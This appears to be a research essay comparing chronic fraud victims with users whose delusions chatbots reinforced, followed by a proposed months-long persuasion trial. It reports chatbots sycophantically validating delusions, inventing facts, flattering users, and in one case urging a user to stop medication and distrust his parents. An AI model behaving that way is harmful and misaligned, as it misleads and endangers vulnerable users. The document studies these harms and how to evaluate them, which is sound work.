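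Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The impartial chatbot very rarely led the user to 99% confidence in the false claim, but a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent facts did so in half of the conversations. Warning the user about sycophancy lowered the risk but didn't eliminate it. The chatbot never had a goal of convincing the user of anything in particular. The simulation shows that sycophantic replies can lead a user into false confidence, but because the simulated user had nobody else to ask, it doesn't show how often this would happen to people who can also talk to someone sceptical.

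Records of real conversations look much like this loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who believed chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Software classified the messages, agreeing with human reviewers 78% of the time. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The study excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell how much more sycophantic these conversations were than usual.

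In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which includes a user forming false beliefs, making moral judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it mostly did so by validating what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up. In most of the patterns they identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

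In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

### Tests of newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would respond any better. They took 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another AI then judged whether the reply contained behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

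Such delusional behaviours appeared in 86% of the replies that users originally received. The rate was 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Part of the apparent improvement is regression to the mean, because the researchers selected conversations that went badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but its rate was only 50% when it answered the same messages again. That 50% is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4 than the original 86%.

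Newer and larger models were not consistently safer. Longer histories made some behaviours more common, with delusional replies rising by about four percentage points for every 100 earlier messages included. Nolan (2025) reports that Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, so a test with 20 messages probably understates the risk in the longest conversations. The test also does not show how a user would have reacted to a better reply, because the next message always came from the original transcript. Developers have released newer models since the test came out in August 2026.

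### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a search of more than three years of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The table compares these figures with those from Anthropic's study.

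| Source | What it counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 of about 800 million |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076% | about 1,140 of 1.5 million |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | about 720 of 1.5 million |
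| Vanderbilt | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% | 28 of 215,712 |

The percentages measure different things, although they look similar. OpenAI's figure includes anyone who seems unwell, even if their illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. Anthropic's figures are for conversations rather than people, so one person could account for many of those conversations. They also depend on an AI classifier whose ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

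The Vanderbilt figure probably misses cases, because the researchers searched doctors' notes for terms such as "ChatGPT", and a doctor who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record about them. The records also don't include people who never sought treatment.

Sharma and colleagues also noticed that most users who had acted on a distorted belief still seemed to hold it. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. But a transcript can't show whether someone changed their mind after the conversation ended.

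### Did the chatbot cause the belief?

People had delusions long before chatbots existed, and those who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening to them. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of cases and was only the subject of the delusion in another 21%. They rarely thought it had triggered new symptoms.

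*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned that it couldn't replace him or recover his full consciousness, but also told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could talk to him. The chat logs show that the chatbot helped shape this belief. But her prescription stimulant, history of depression and self-described tendency toward magical thinking may also have contributed.

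Her delusions cleared within a week of treatment, then returned three months later. By then she had stopped taking the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep again. She was also using the newer GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse suggests her illness could produce the belief without a sycophantic chatbot, at least after the idea had become familiar to her.

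Larger collections of cases have a selection problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that users, relatives and friends had submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the reports, and 50 of those described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. People who blame a chatbot are the most likely to submit a report, so these proportions don't apply to users in general. The reports were also often brief, so some may have left out validation that did happen.

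Among people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. The share across all the reports was 32%, but that probably understates earlier mental illness because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about a diagnosis.

Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Changes to ChatGPT may have contributed, since in April OpenAI released an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. But more people were also using chatbots, which could partly explain the timing. OpenAI had also withdrawn the update by the time Brooks asked about pi, so the update alone can't explain his case.

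The transcripts show chatbots reinforcing delusions in some people, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots create delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and it comes mainly from a few cases like Brooks's.

### Secrecy and correction without a fraudster

Brooks played down the theory to his brother because he expected disapproval, as some fraud victims do with their payments. In Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, the parents of a 13-year-old girl discovered three months of chatbot messages only after confiscating her phone. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. (She also had a fever and severe insomnia when she reached hospital, so physical illness may have contributed to her delusions.)

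Grandiose beliefs can also make people less secretive. ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact the police, security agencies and dozens of scientists, whereas a romance fraudster would want a victim to avoid such contact. Contacting them probably helped him, because their silence added to his doubts.

Some chatbots have turned users against the people around them. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a mother reports that a chatbot portrayed her son's parents as dangerous and told him to stop taking his medication. ChatGPT's response to Brooks's brother was gentler, but it gave Brooks a reason to discount the objection. Fraudsters deliberately do much the same thing when they tell victims that their families won't understand.

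Resistance to correction varied widely. Brooks kept his belief after his brother warned him, but gave it up after half an hour of comparing chatbots. Alary still believed after a stay in a psychiatric ward. The 19-year-old's conviction took about three months to fade. Many chronic fraud victims hold out for longer, but they are also dealing with a fraudster who is working to keep them involved and can answer doubts with a forged document, a new story or an accomplice. ChatGPT, by contrast, defended Brooks's theory at first but abandoned it when he confronted it with Gemini's arguments.

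No outside party planned to deceive Brooks or take his savings. He did buy a $275 annual subscription when ChatGPT told him he needed it to continue, and his lawsuit alleges that OpenAI designed the product to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. Even if the allegation is true, the product was designed to keep all its users engaged, not to con one of them. Relatives in these cases have no impostor to expose, but they can ask the chatbot the same question in neutral terms and show the user how the answer changes.

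## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT were more like a romance fraud than like any experiment on AI persuasion. Unlike the participants in most experiments, he talked to the same partner day after day, acted on what he came to believe, and hid some of it from a brother who objected.

| | Mail scams | Romance fraud | One AI conversation | Covert UBI chatbot | Delusional chatbot conversations |
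|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts contact | The scammer | Usually the fraudster, later both | The researchers | The user, who is paid to | The user |
| How often it recurs | Unknown, but chronic victims pay about every 20 days | Often daily, for weeks or months | It doesn't | Ten or more chats a week, few of them persuasive | Often daily, for hours |
| Has the person paid or acted? | Yes, sometimes hundreds of times | Yes, often with large sums | Rarely, beyond a small donation or a petition | No | Often, for example by contacting officials or stopping medication |
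| Do others know? | Often not | Often not, or only late | Not recorded | Not recorded | Some do |
| Has anyone tried to correct the belief? | Relatives and postal inspectors | Relatives, banks and police | Seldom | No | Relatives, doctors and other chatbots |
| What researchers measured | Payments | Payments, bank files and interviews | Opinions, sometimes again months later | Opinions, weekly and at the end | Transcripts and clinical notes |

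The measures hardly overlap, and even perfect fraud records could not be put on the same scale as a ten-point shift in agreement with a policy. The two literatures can still be compared on why false beliefs last.

### Three explanations of a lasting false belief

Suppose someone still believes in a prize a year after the first letter. The original persuasion may have changed their memory or outlook in a way that lasts without reinforcement. The persuader may instead keep renewing a belief that would otherwise fade. Or the person may have been unusually susceptible from the start, so that many other persuaders would have succeeded too.

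Criminologists use the term "risk heterogeneity" for susceptibility. They would class both a durable trace and renewal as "state dependence", because in each case the earlier contact raises the later risk. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Durable trace | Renewal | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact stops | The belief stays | The belief fades | This belief may fade, but the person stays open to others |
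| A new persuader appears | Does best by building on the old belief | Can succeed with many people, given enough contact | Succeeds quickly with this person and seldom with others |
| Someone presents contrary evidence | The belief resists, or weakens but still affects reasoning | The belief weakens, then recovers once the persuader replies | The belief may weaken easily, but another can replace it |

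The prediction about susceptibility and contrary evidence is the shakiest. Someone who believed everyone would trust a bank employee as readily as a fraudster, but Mr. Lee believed his supposed fiancée and not his bank's president or an FBI agent. If he was susceptible, it must have been to something narrower, such as the promise of a rich marriage. But if we define susceptibility as openness to whatever a person ended up believing, it fits every case after the fact and so can't predict any of them. To make a useful prediction, researchers have to name the trait and measure it before the fraud, as Leguizamon and colleagues did with financial vulnerability.

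The explanations can also be true together. A susceptible person who pays once gets more letters, and enough letters might turn a passing hope into a settled belief.

### How the explanations fit the evidence

In the one-month AI follow-up, the shift in political opinions had a half-life of about 24 days. If belief in a prize faded at that rate, 56% of it would remain after 20 days, the average gap between chronic victims' later payments. Less than 1% would remain after 201 days, the average gap between the first and second payments. At the slower rate found between one and ten months, about a fifth might remain after the longer gap. Belief in a prize may well fade differently from an opinion on UK policy. Still, on these figures, someone could pay every three weeks for years without any single letter having a lasting effect.

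After the four mail operations shut down, many of their old customers paid other scammers. Susceptibility to scams would explain this, and so would renewed persuasion by whoever had bought the customer lists. A lasting belief that such letters are sometimes genuine might also explain it, but lasting faith in Maria Duval can't.

A national American survey described by Titus and Gover gives some support to the idea that exposure matters more than susceptibility. The key factor was whether an attempted fraud reached someone at all, and once it did, no demographic characteristic predicted whether it would succeed. But age and education are crude measures of susceptibility, and many of the reported frauds were overpriced goods or bad repairs, which don't require the victim to hold a false belief for long.

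The AI follow-ups are a cleaner test of what happens when contact stops. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of AI's original effect remained, on average, after the political conversations. The corrections of conspiracy beliefs barely faded in two months. That effect seems much more durable, although newspapers and friends may have kept reinforcing the accepted account.

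Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes opinions more after a delay than it did at first. One proposed reason is that people initially discount the message because they distrust the communicator, then later remember the message without remembering who sent it. If this happens in fraud, a warning about the scammer could lose its influence before the scammer's story does. The effects of political AI persuasion shrank over time, but participants had been given little reason to distrust the chatbot.

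The eight-week experiment was a weak test of renewal. The chatbot was available throughout, but according to Velez and colleagues, it raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, so there was little persuasion to renew. The effect was larger among people with a recent opening, which fits renewal but is only a correlation.

The same experiment is a weak test of susceptibility. Participants who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not depend on how strongly people initially felt about UBI.

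Renewal fits this evidence best, and none of the evidence requires a strong durable trace. Susceptibility is harder to judge because people who look susceptible in the mail records have probably also received more letters.

### Beliefs that survive a correction

Contrary evidence can weaken a belief without ending its influence. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines it as explicitly retracted information continuing to affect people's memory, reasoning and decisions.

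*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment. Participants read a report about a warehouse fire that blames carelessly stored flammable liquids. Some then read a correction saying the liquids did not cause it. When researchers later ask what could have caused the explosions, these people still tend to cite the liquids, although they remember the details of the story well. They cite the liquids less than people who never saw the correction, but often more than people who never read about the liquids.

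*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* gives two kinds of reason why people still rely on a claim after it has been corrected. A correction can rule out the supposed cause of a fire without supplying another, so people fall back on the old cause to make sense of the story. They may also recall the false claim without recalling that it was false. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains that repetition makes this worse because a familiar claim comes to mind more easily. So a persuader who keeps repeating a story may both renew belief in it and strengthen the memory of it.

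The missing explanation matters a great deal in fraud. Proof that Gerald was not a diamond magnate would not have told Sherri Tyson who had been writing to her, or why he had seemed to care. Research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) suggests that people need a coherent alternative account to fill such a gap. The postal inspectors provided one with their brochure about who the scammers were, as did the bank employee who shared case studies of romance scams. The British woman filled the gap herself by deciding that criminals had interfered with a genuine win, so she still believed in the prize.

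The laboratory effect differs from chronic fraud because participants have no stake in the warehouse and no reason to dispute the correction, whereas many chronic victims reject it. Continued influence better describes someone who accepts that one prize letter was fake but still finds the next one plausible.

It is also unclear how far the effect applies to beliefs about people. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on whether retracted allegations continue to affect impressions of someone. An allegation may keep its influence only if it fits with what else people know about the person, and most experiments provide only a list of unrelated behaviours. A romance fraudster provides months of connected detail, so the effect could be stronger in victims of romance fraud, but nobody seems to have tested this on them.

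Anne remembered her husband becoming more committed to the sweepstakes as the family argued with him. If their objections caused this, it was a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets. Backfire effects are rare in experiments. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites large replications in which corrections on dozens of divisive issues generally moved people towards the facts. In the study's own experiment, however, some participants reported feeling more committed to their position after a chatbot argued from values that conflicted with it. A family quarrel about money may be more like an argument over values than a factual correction.

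Even a successful correction may not change what someone does. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which messages reduced false beliefs about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to be vaccinated. Similarly, the man who posted £5 after officials had explained the fraud may have believed them and sent the money anyway.

### Hovland's puzzle, in reverse

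In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why persuasion experiments often changed people's opinions while surveys suggested that the mass media affected few people. He argued that researchers using the two methods were studying different situations. An experimenter shows the message to every participant and tends to pick an issue on which opinions can still change. In ordinary life, people choose much of what they read and watch, and they talk about it with friends and family.

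Iyengar (2008), in *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research*, adds that surveys have trouble even establishing who saw a message. In one set of experiments, more than half of the people who watched a political advertisement couldn't recall it about 30 minutes later. Relying on memory can also reverse a result. Experiments found that negative campaign advertisements made people less likely to intend to vote, while surveys found that people who remembered such advertisements were more likely to vote. People who already planned to vote probably paid more attention to the campaign and so remembered more of the advertisements.

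In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory experiment or a field experiment. In the laboratory, one group read four political stories from the local newspaper and answered questions in the same session. In the field, one group received free Sunday newspapers containing the same stories, then a survey by post. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory. The difference seemed to shrink when the delay between reading and answering was similar, which suggests that part of it came from how soon the researchers asked.

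AI experiments guarantee that participants see the message and question them immediately afterwards. Hovland and Jerit's team would expect both features to enlarge an effect. Outside experiments, exposure is rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

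The mismatch is reversed for fraud, where experiments find modest effects that mostly fade and the extreme cases come from ordinary life. Much of this difference comes from selection by outcome, which means choosing people to study because of what eventually happened to them. The postal databases list people who paid and omit those who threw every letter away.

If one recipient in 20 ever paid, chronic victims, who made up 8.8% of payers, would be about one in 230 recipients. The average would be 0.43 payments per recipient, compared with 8.6 per payer. An AI experiment recruits people before anyone knows how they will respond, so its participants correspond to the recipients. Comparing the participants' average response with a chronic victim's history makes fraudsters look far more persuasive than they are.

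Comparing chronic victims with Brooks and other people who had delusional chatbot conversations is fairer, because both groups are selected because they were harmed. But this comparison can't show how often either kind of harm occurs.

### What a single session can't reveal

The single-session experiment still isn't a good guide to chronic belief. If renewal keeps a belief going, an experiment that stops after one conversation leaves out the cause it would need to study. The belief should then fade, as it does in the experiment.

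Participants also have nothing invested in the belief. Someone who has paid 403 times, quarrelled with relatives or written to the National Security Agency has gained reasons since the first day to hope that the belief is true. Participants usually have nothing to hide either, and they go back to friends and family who can challenge what the AI told them. A victim who keeps a secret avoids the conversations that Hovland thought were part of how persuasion works in ordinary life.

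A small average effect can also come from large changes in a few people. The covert chatbot's effect on views of UBI was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If one participant in 80 had moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else had moved, the average would have been the same. There is no sign that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out.

Voluntary exposure protects people less than Hovland's argument might suggest. It limits political persuasion because few people want a chatbot to lecture them on policy, but people do want company, praise and good news about money. Brooks returned to ChatGPT for hours every day without anyone paying him. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the people who tried three AIs preferred to continue with the one that agreed with them. When people enjoy hearing the persuasive message, choice increases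 their exposure to it.

### Where the comparison fails

Fraudsters seek people out, while most chatbots reply only after a user writes to them. Titus and Gover describe a 1995 survey of 745 victims of telemarketing fraud, 46% of whom had received a call about a prize, a purchase or a charity within the past week. Fraudulent sellers also work from scripts called "objections", which answer every reason a person might give for not taking part, and they switch between flattery and bullying depending on how the call is going. Most chatbots aren't set up to defend a particular belief.

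A fraudster can also make money while putting off almost everyone, because the mail operations took most of their money from 9% of their victims. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot needs ordinary users to stay. Velez and colleagues replayed messages from the covert conversations with an instruction to persuade openly, then scored the replies using a model trained to predict users' preferences. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. These scores are only a model's estimate of what people would like, but real users of the covert chatbot were also less willing to keep using it.

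Fraud victims also have a financial motive to keep believing. A participant who goes back to their old view of UBI loses nothing, but a victim who stops believing has to give up hope of the payout and accept that the money already paid is gone, so victims are likely to resist contrary evidence more. Some victims also pay as a long-odds gamble, so evidence about why people keep paying doesn't always explain persistent belief.

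Because of these differences, and because most political effects fade, chronic fraud is a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots will affect ordinary users. The differences matter much less when a fraudster operates the chatbot. It would write first, choose people who had paid before, return every day and ask for money, so the records of chronic victims would apply almost directly. The disguised AI that Gressel and colleagues tested did some of this and won more trust than the humans it was compared with, but only for a week. It is unknown whether an AI could keep someone believing for months despite warnings from their bank and family.

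## How to test for lasting belief change and dependence

Google tests whether its models can manipulate people, but the test it described for Gemini 3 Pro ended within a single session. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could span months. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

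Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Everyone rated their views before and after, and could donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but its advantage was not significantly larger than its predecessor's. Google concluded that the results were not near the level that would trigger a closer assessment.

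*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants learned about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. They then rated their views again and made choices that seemed to cost them money, such as giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement. The AI had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements. The researchers then told participants what the study was about, but did not check whether those in the investment group would have made the same choice a week later.

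The scoring would also make it hard to measure how much of an effect remained. For people who began on the opposite side from the AI, the researchers counted only whether they crossed the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not. The flashcards were also one-sided, so the results show how much more persuasive the AI was than one-sided reading, not its total effect on people's views. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings future tests might cover, and these are the closest to romance fraud.

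Developers disagree about how much attention persuasion deserves. In 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks its safety framework tracks, while the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory included persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The test is useful because a model that refuses can't do harm in this way, but it doesn't measure any effect on people.

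The EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But people may lose their savings or stop seeing their friends months after the first conversation, so passing a test that ends the same day is weak evidence that a model won't cause these harms.

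Google argues against very costly security for models that reach its manipulation threshold because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Both reasons also support longer tests, since slow harm won't show up in a single session, and someone who stops confiding in friends and relatives has lost one of those defences.

### Eight weeks of contact and six months of follow-up

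No study appears to have tested AI's effects on both entrenched belief and dependence over several months. Such a study could randomly assign participants, as AI experiments do, and track them over a long period, as fraud records make possible.

Suppose the AI argues about the claim that students remember more of a lecture if they take notes by hand than if they type. This claim is harmless, few people care deeply about it, and there are honest arguments on both sides. Participants rate their confidence that it is true from 0% to 100%. Software randomly assigns each person a side, for or against, and one of six groups. Those given the AI talk to it for 15 minutes twice a week.

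| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, continued | AI argues for the assigned side | AI argues for the assigned side |
| Repeated, withdrawn | AI argues for the assigned side | No AI |
| Neutral, continued | AI discusses other subjects | AI discusses other subjects |
| Neutral, withdrawn | AI discusses other subjects | No AI |
| One session | AI discusses other subjects | The same, except for one persuasive conversation in week 8 |
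| No AI | No AI | No AI |

Comparing the one-session group with the repeated, continued group shows whether persuasion builds up. Both groups hear the AI's arguments in week 8, and by then both have known the AI for eight weeks. If the repeated group has moved further towards the assigned side, the earlier arguments must have contributed, because the groups don't differ in how recently they heard the AI's arguments or how long they have known it.

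Withdrawing the AI from some participants halfway through tests whether a belief lasts on its own or only because the AI keeps renewing it. Suppose that after four weeks, average confidence in the assigned side is 65% in the repeated groups and 50% in the neutral ones. If people in the repeated groups who then lose the AI are still at 64% four weeks later, the persuasion has had a lasting effect. If they have dropped to 51% while those who kept the AI are still at 65%, the AI was renewing a belief that fades without it. One neutral group also loses the AI, because losing a familiar assistant might itself affect people's answers.

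Researchers would survey everyone again one week, one month and six months after their last conversation, with the group without AI answering on the same dates. The first two surveys would detect any rapid early loss of the belief change, and the third would measure what was left. Researchers should also ask whether people had read or talked about note-taking in the meantime, since that could renew the belief and be mistaken for a lasting effect of the conversations.

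The third explanation is susceptibility. Before the first conversation, researchers should measure traits that may affect it, such as loneliness, trust in AI and financial vulnerability. After the six-month survey, a different AI could have one conversation with each participant and argue for an unrelated claim. If the same people change their beliefs most both times, some people are probably easier to persuade in general. If the repeated groups change their beliefs more on average than the neutral groups, the eight weeks of persuasion have made people more susceptible.

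### Challenging the belief

In week 6, some people in each group would get a corrective challenge, in which a human expert independent of the AI gives them the best evidence against their assigned side. The AI should not have already discussed this evidence with them, since people who have heard a good reply to it would have reason to change their views less.

Participants would rate the claim immediately after seeing the evidence against it and again in week 8. If confidence falls and then recovers only among people who can go back to the AI, the AI is renewing the belief. If even people who lost access to the AI two weeks earlier stay confident despite the evidence, that suggests the AI had a lasting effect on the belief.

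Comparing changes in percentage points would be misleading, because the same evidence should move a confident person by fewer points. Suppose the expert's evidence should halve the odds that the claim is true. Someone at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 2, or 33%. Someone at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The first person moves 17 points and the second only 8, though both gave the evidence equal weight. A belief is entrenched if the odds change by a smaller factor in persuaded people than in neutral people who hear the same evidence.

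### Measuring what people do

A choice with money at stake shows whether people will act on the belief. Each participant could receive £5 and bet any part of it on the result of a real memory test that other students are about to take. Akbulut and colleagues similarly let people in their investment study stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen.

If each £1 bet returns £2 when the participant is right, they can expect to profit on average only if they are more than 50% confident. If it returns £1.25, they need to be more than 80% confident (1 ÷ 1.25). Offering both bets gives a rough measure of confidence when money is at stake. Their short odds also exclude the kind of long-odds gamble that led the British man to keep posting £5. Some people dislike betting whatever they believe, so the neutral groups need the same offer. Repeating the offer at six months would show whether any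 lasting trace affects behaviour.

Researchers could also test whether participants are willing to tell other people about the claim. They could offer a small payment to anyone who discusses it with a friend and has the friend send in a comment. If people in the repeated groups refuse more often than those in the neutral groups, persuasion may be making them secretive. Their refusal would show that they were avoiding a likely source of correction, though it wouldn't explain why a belief lasts. Velez and colleagues asked whether people would recommend their chatbot to a friend, but someone can recommend a chatbot without mentioning what it has convinced them of.

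The last measure is how much people still rely on the AI after losing access to it. They would face an everyday decision, such as choosing a phone contract. They could search the web, call a friend, decide alone, or give up part of their payment to get the AI back for a day. The amount they would pay measures how much they want the AI, and researchers can compare that amount with what the group that never had it would pay.

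Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that performance can fall just because a useful tool is missing, even if the person hasn't changed, so doing worse without the AI is not enough to show dependence. A driver who gets lost without a navigation app may have had no better sense of direction before using one. The group without AI shows how well people do if they have never had the tool. In one study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, medical trainees kept reproducing an AI's systematic bias in later decisions they made without it. A missing tool can't explain that, because the trainees had learned the bias.

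This trial could also test whether dependence makes people easier to influence. For the final conversation, software could randomly assign participants to either the AI they already know or a new one. If the familiar AI is more persuasive, especially with participants who would have paid the most to get it back, dependence may be increasing its influence.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect:

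*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With an SD of 25 points, *n* is about 9,800 divided by the square of the effect.

In the 2026 political experiments, AI's immediate effect was 12.9 points, which would take about 59 people per group to detect. Five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points, which would take about 2,715 people per group to detect, 46 times as many.

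Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's earlier rating, because much of the variation in later answers comes from differences that existed at the start. If the two ratings have a correlation of *r*, researchers can multiply the sample size by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce a sample of 2,715 to about 980, while a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to about 2,040. A harmless, unfamiliar claim about note-taking is safer to test than one about national policy, but it may require a larger trial because people's views on it may be less stable.

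Researchers also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. The table shows how many they would need for 980 to remain in each group.

| Dropout as in | Share remaining | Recruits per group |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, final survey after eight weeks | 81% | 1,210 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, after 5–10 months | about two-thirds | 1,470 |
| Carrillo and colleagues, four weekly conversations | 29% | 3,370 |

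The corrective challenge needs fewer people. With the same correlation, about 140 per group would be enough to detect a five-point difference in how the persuaded and neutral groups respond. They have to be additional participants, because people whose belief has been challenged can't also show how it fades when nobody challenges it. If a third of participants dropped out, each group would need about 1,680 recruits, or roughly 10,000 across all six. That is about as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their nine single-session studies.

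Keeping 10,000 people in a trial for eight months would be much harder, though. Velez and colleagues recruited voters by email, and at their rate, recruiting 10,000 participants would take almost 16 million emails. The three states they used have only 13.1 million voters with email addresses on file. They paid each person up to $42 for eight weeks of conversations and the final survey, or up to $420,000 for 10,000 people, before any payment for the other surveys. An AI company could recruit much more easily by inviting its own users.

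Recruiting more people at the start doesn't correct the bias that attrition can cause, so it may be better to spend the money on persuading participants to return.

### When harm is rare

A trial large enough to detect a small average effect can still miss serious harm to a few people. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

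*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When a large study finds no cases of serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about three divided by the number of participants. For 1,000 people, that is 0.3%. For a group as small as the 22 people who finished the week with a disguised AI, the limit is nearly 13%. About 6,700 participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues talked to an AI. Even if researchers had followed all of them for months and found no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.045%, or 450 in every million users.

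Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group. It would still need a comparison group, because some people will become ill during any long study. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about seven of 10,000 participants would show such signs in a typical week, whatever the AI was arguing.

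One solution is to count milder and more common warning signs. For example, researchers could count people whose confidence rises by more than 30 points and who also refuse to discuss the claim with a friend. Detecting a rise in this combination from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, which the trial could almost reach by merging the two repeated groups and merging the two neutral ones. But nobody knows how many people with these signs would later suffer serious harm, so a rise would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't measure the harm.

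### Protecting participants

Akbulut and colleagues protected their participants partly by inventing the investments, supplements and charities, so nobody could invest in a bad fund afterwards. They also kept participants from leaving the browser window to check whether the charities existed. These measures work for one session, but people in a six-month study will look things up, so its claims have to be about something real.

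A true claim would be the safest choice, but there would be no good evidence against it for the corrective challenge, while a false claim would leave people misinformed for months. The note-taking question avoids both problems. However, someone who changes their mind about it doesn't have to admit to losing their savings or being deceived by a partner, so the trial could underestimate how entrenched a more personal belief might become. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

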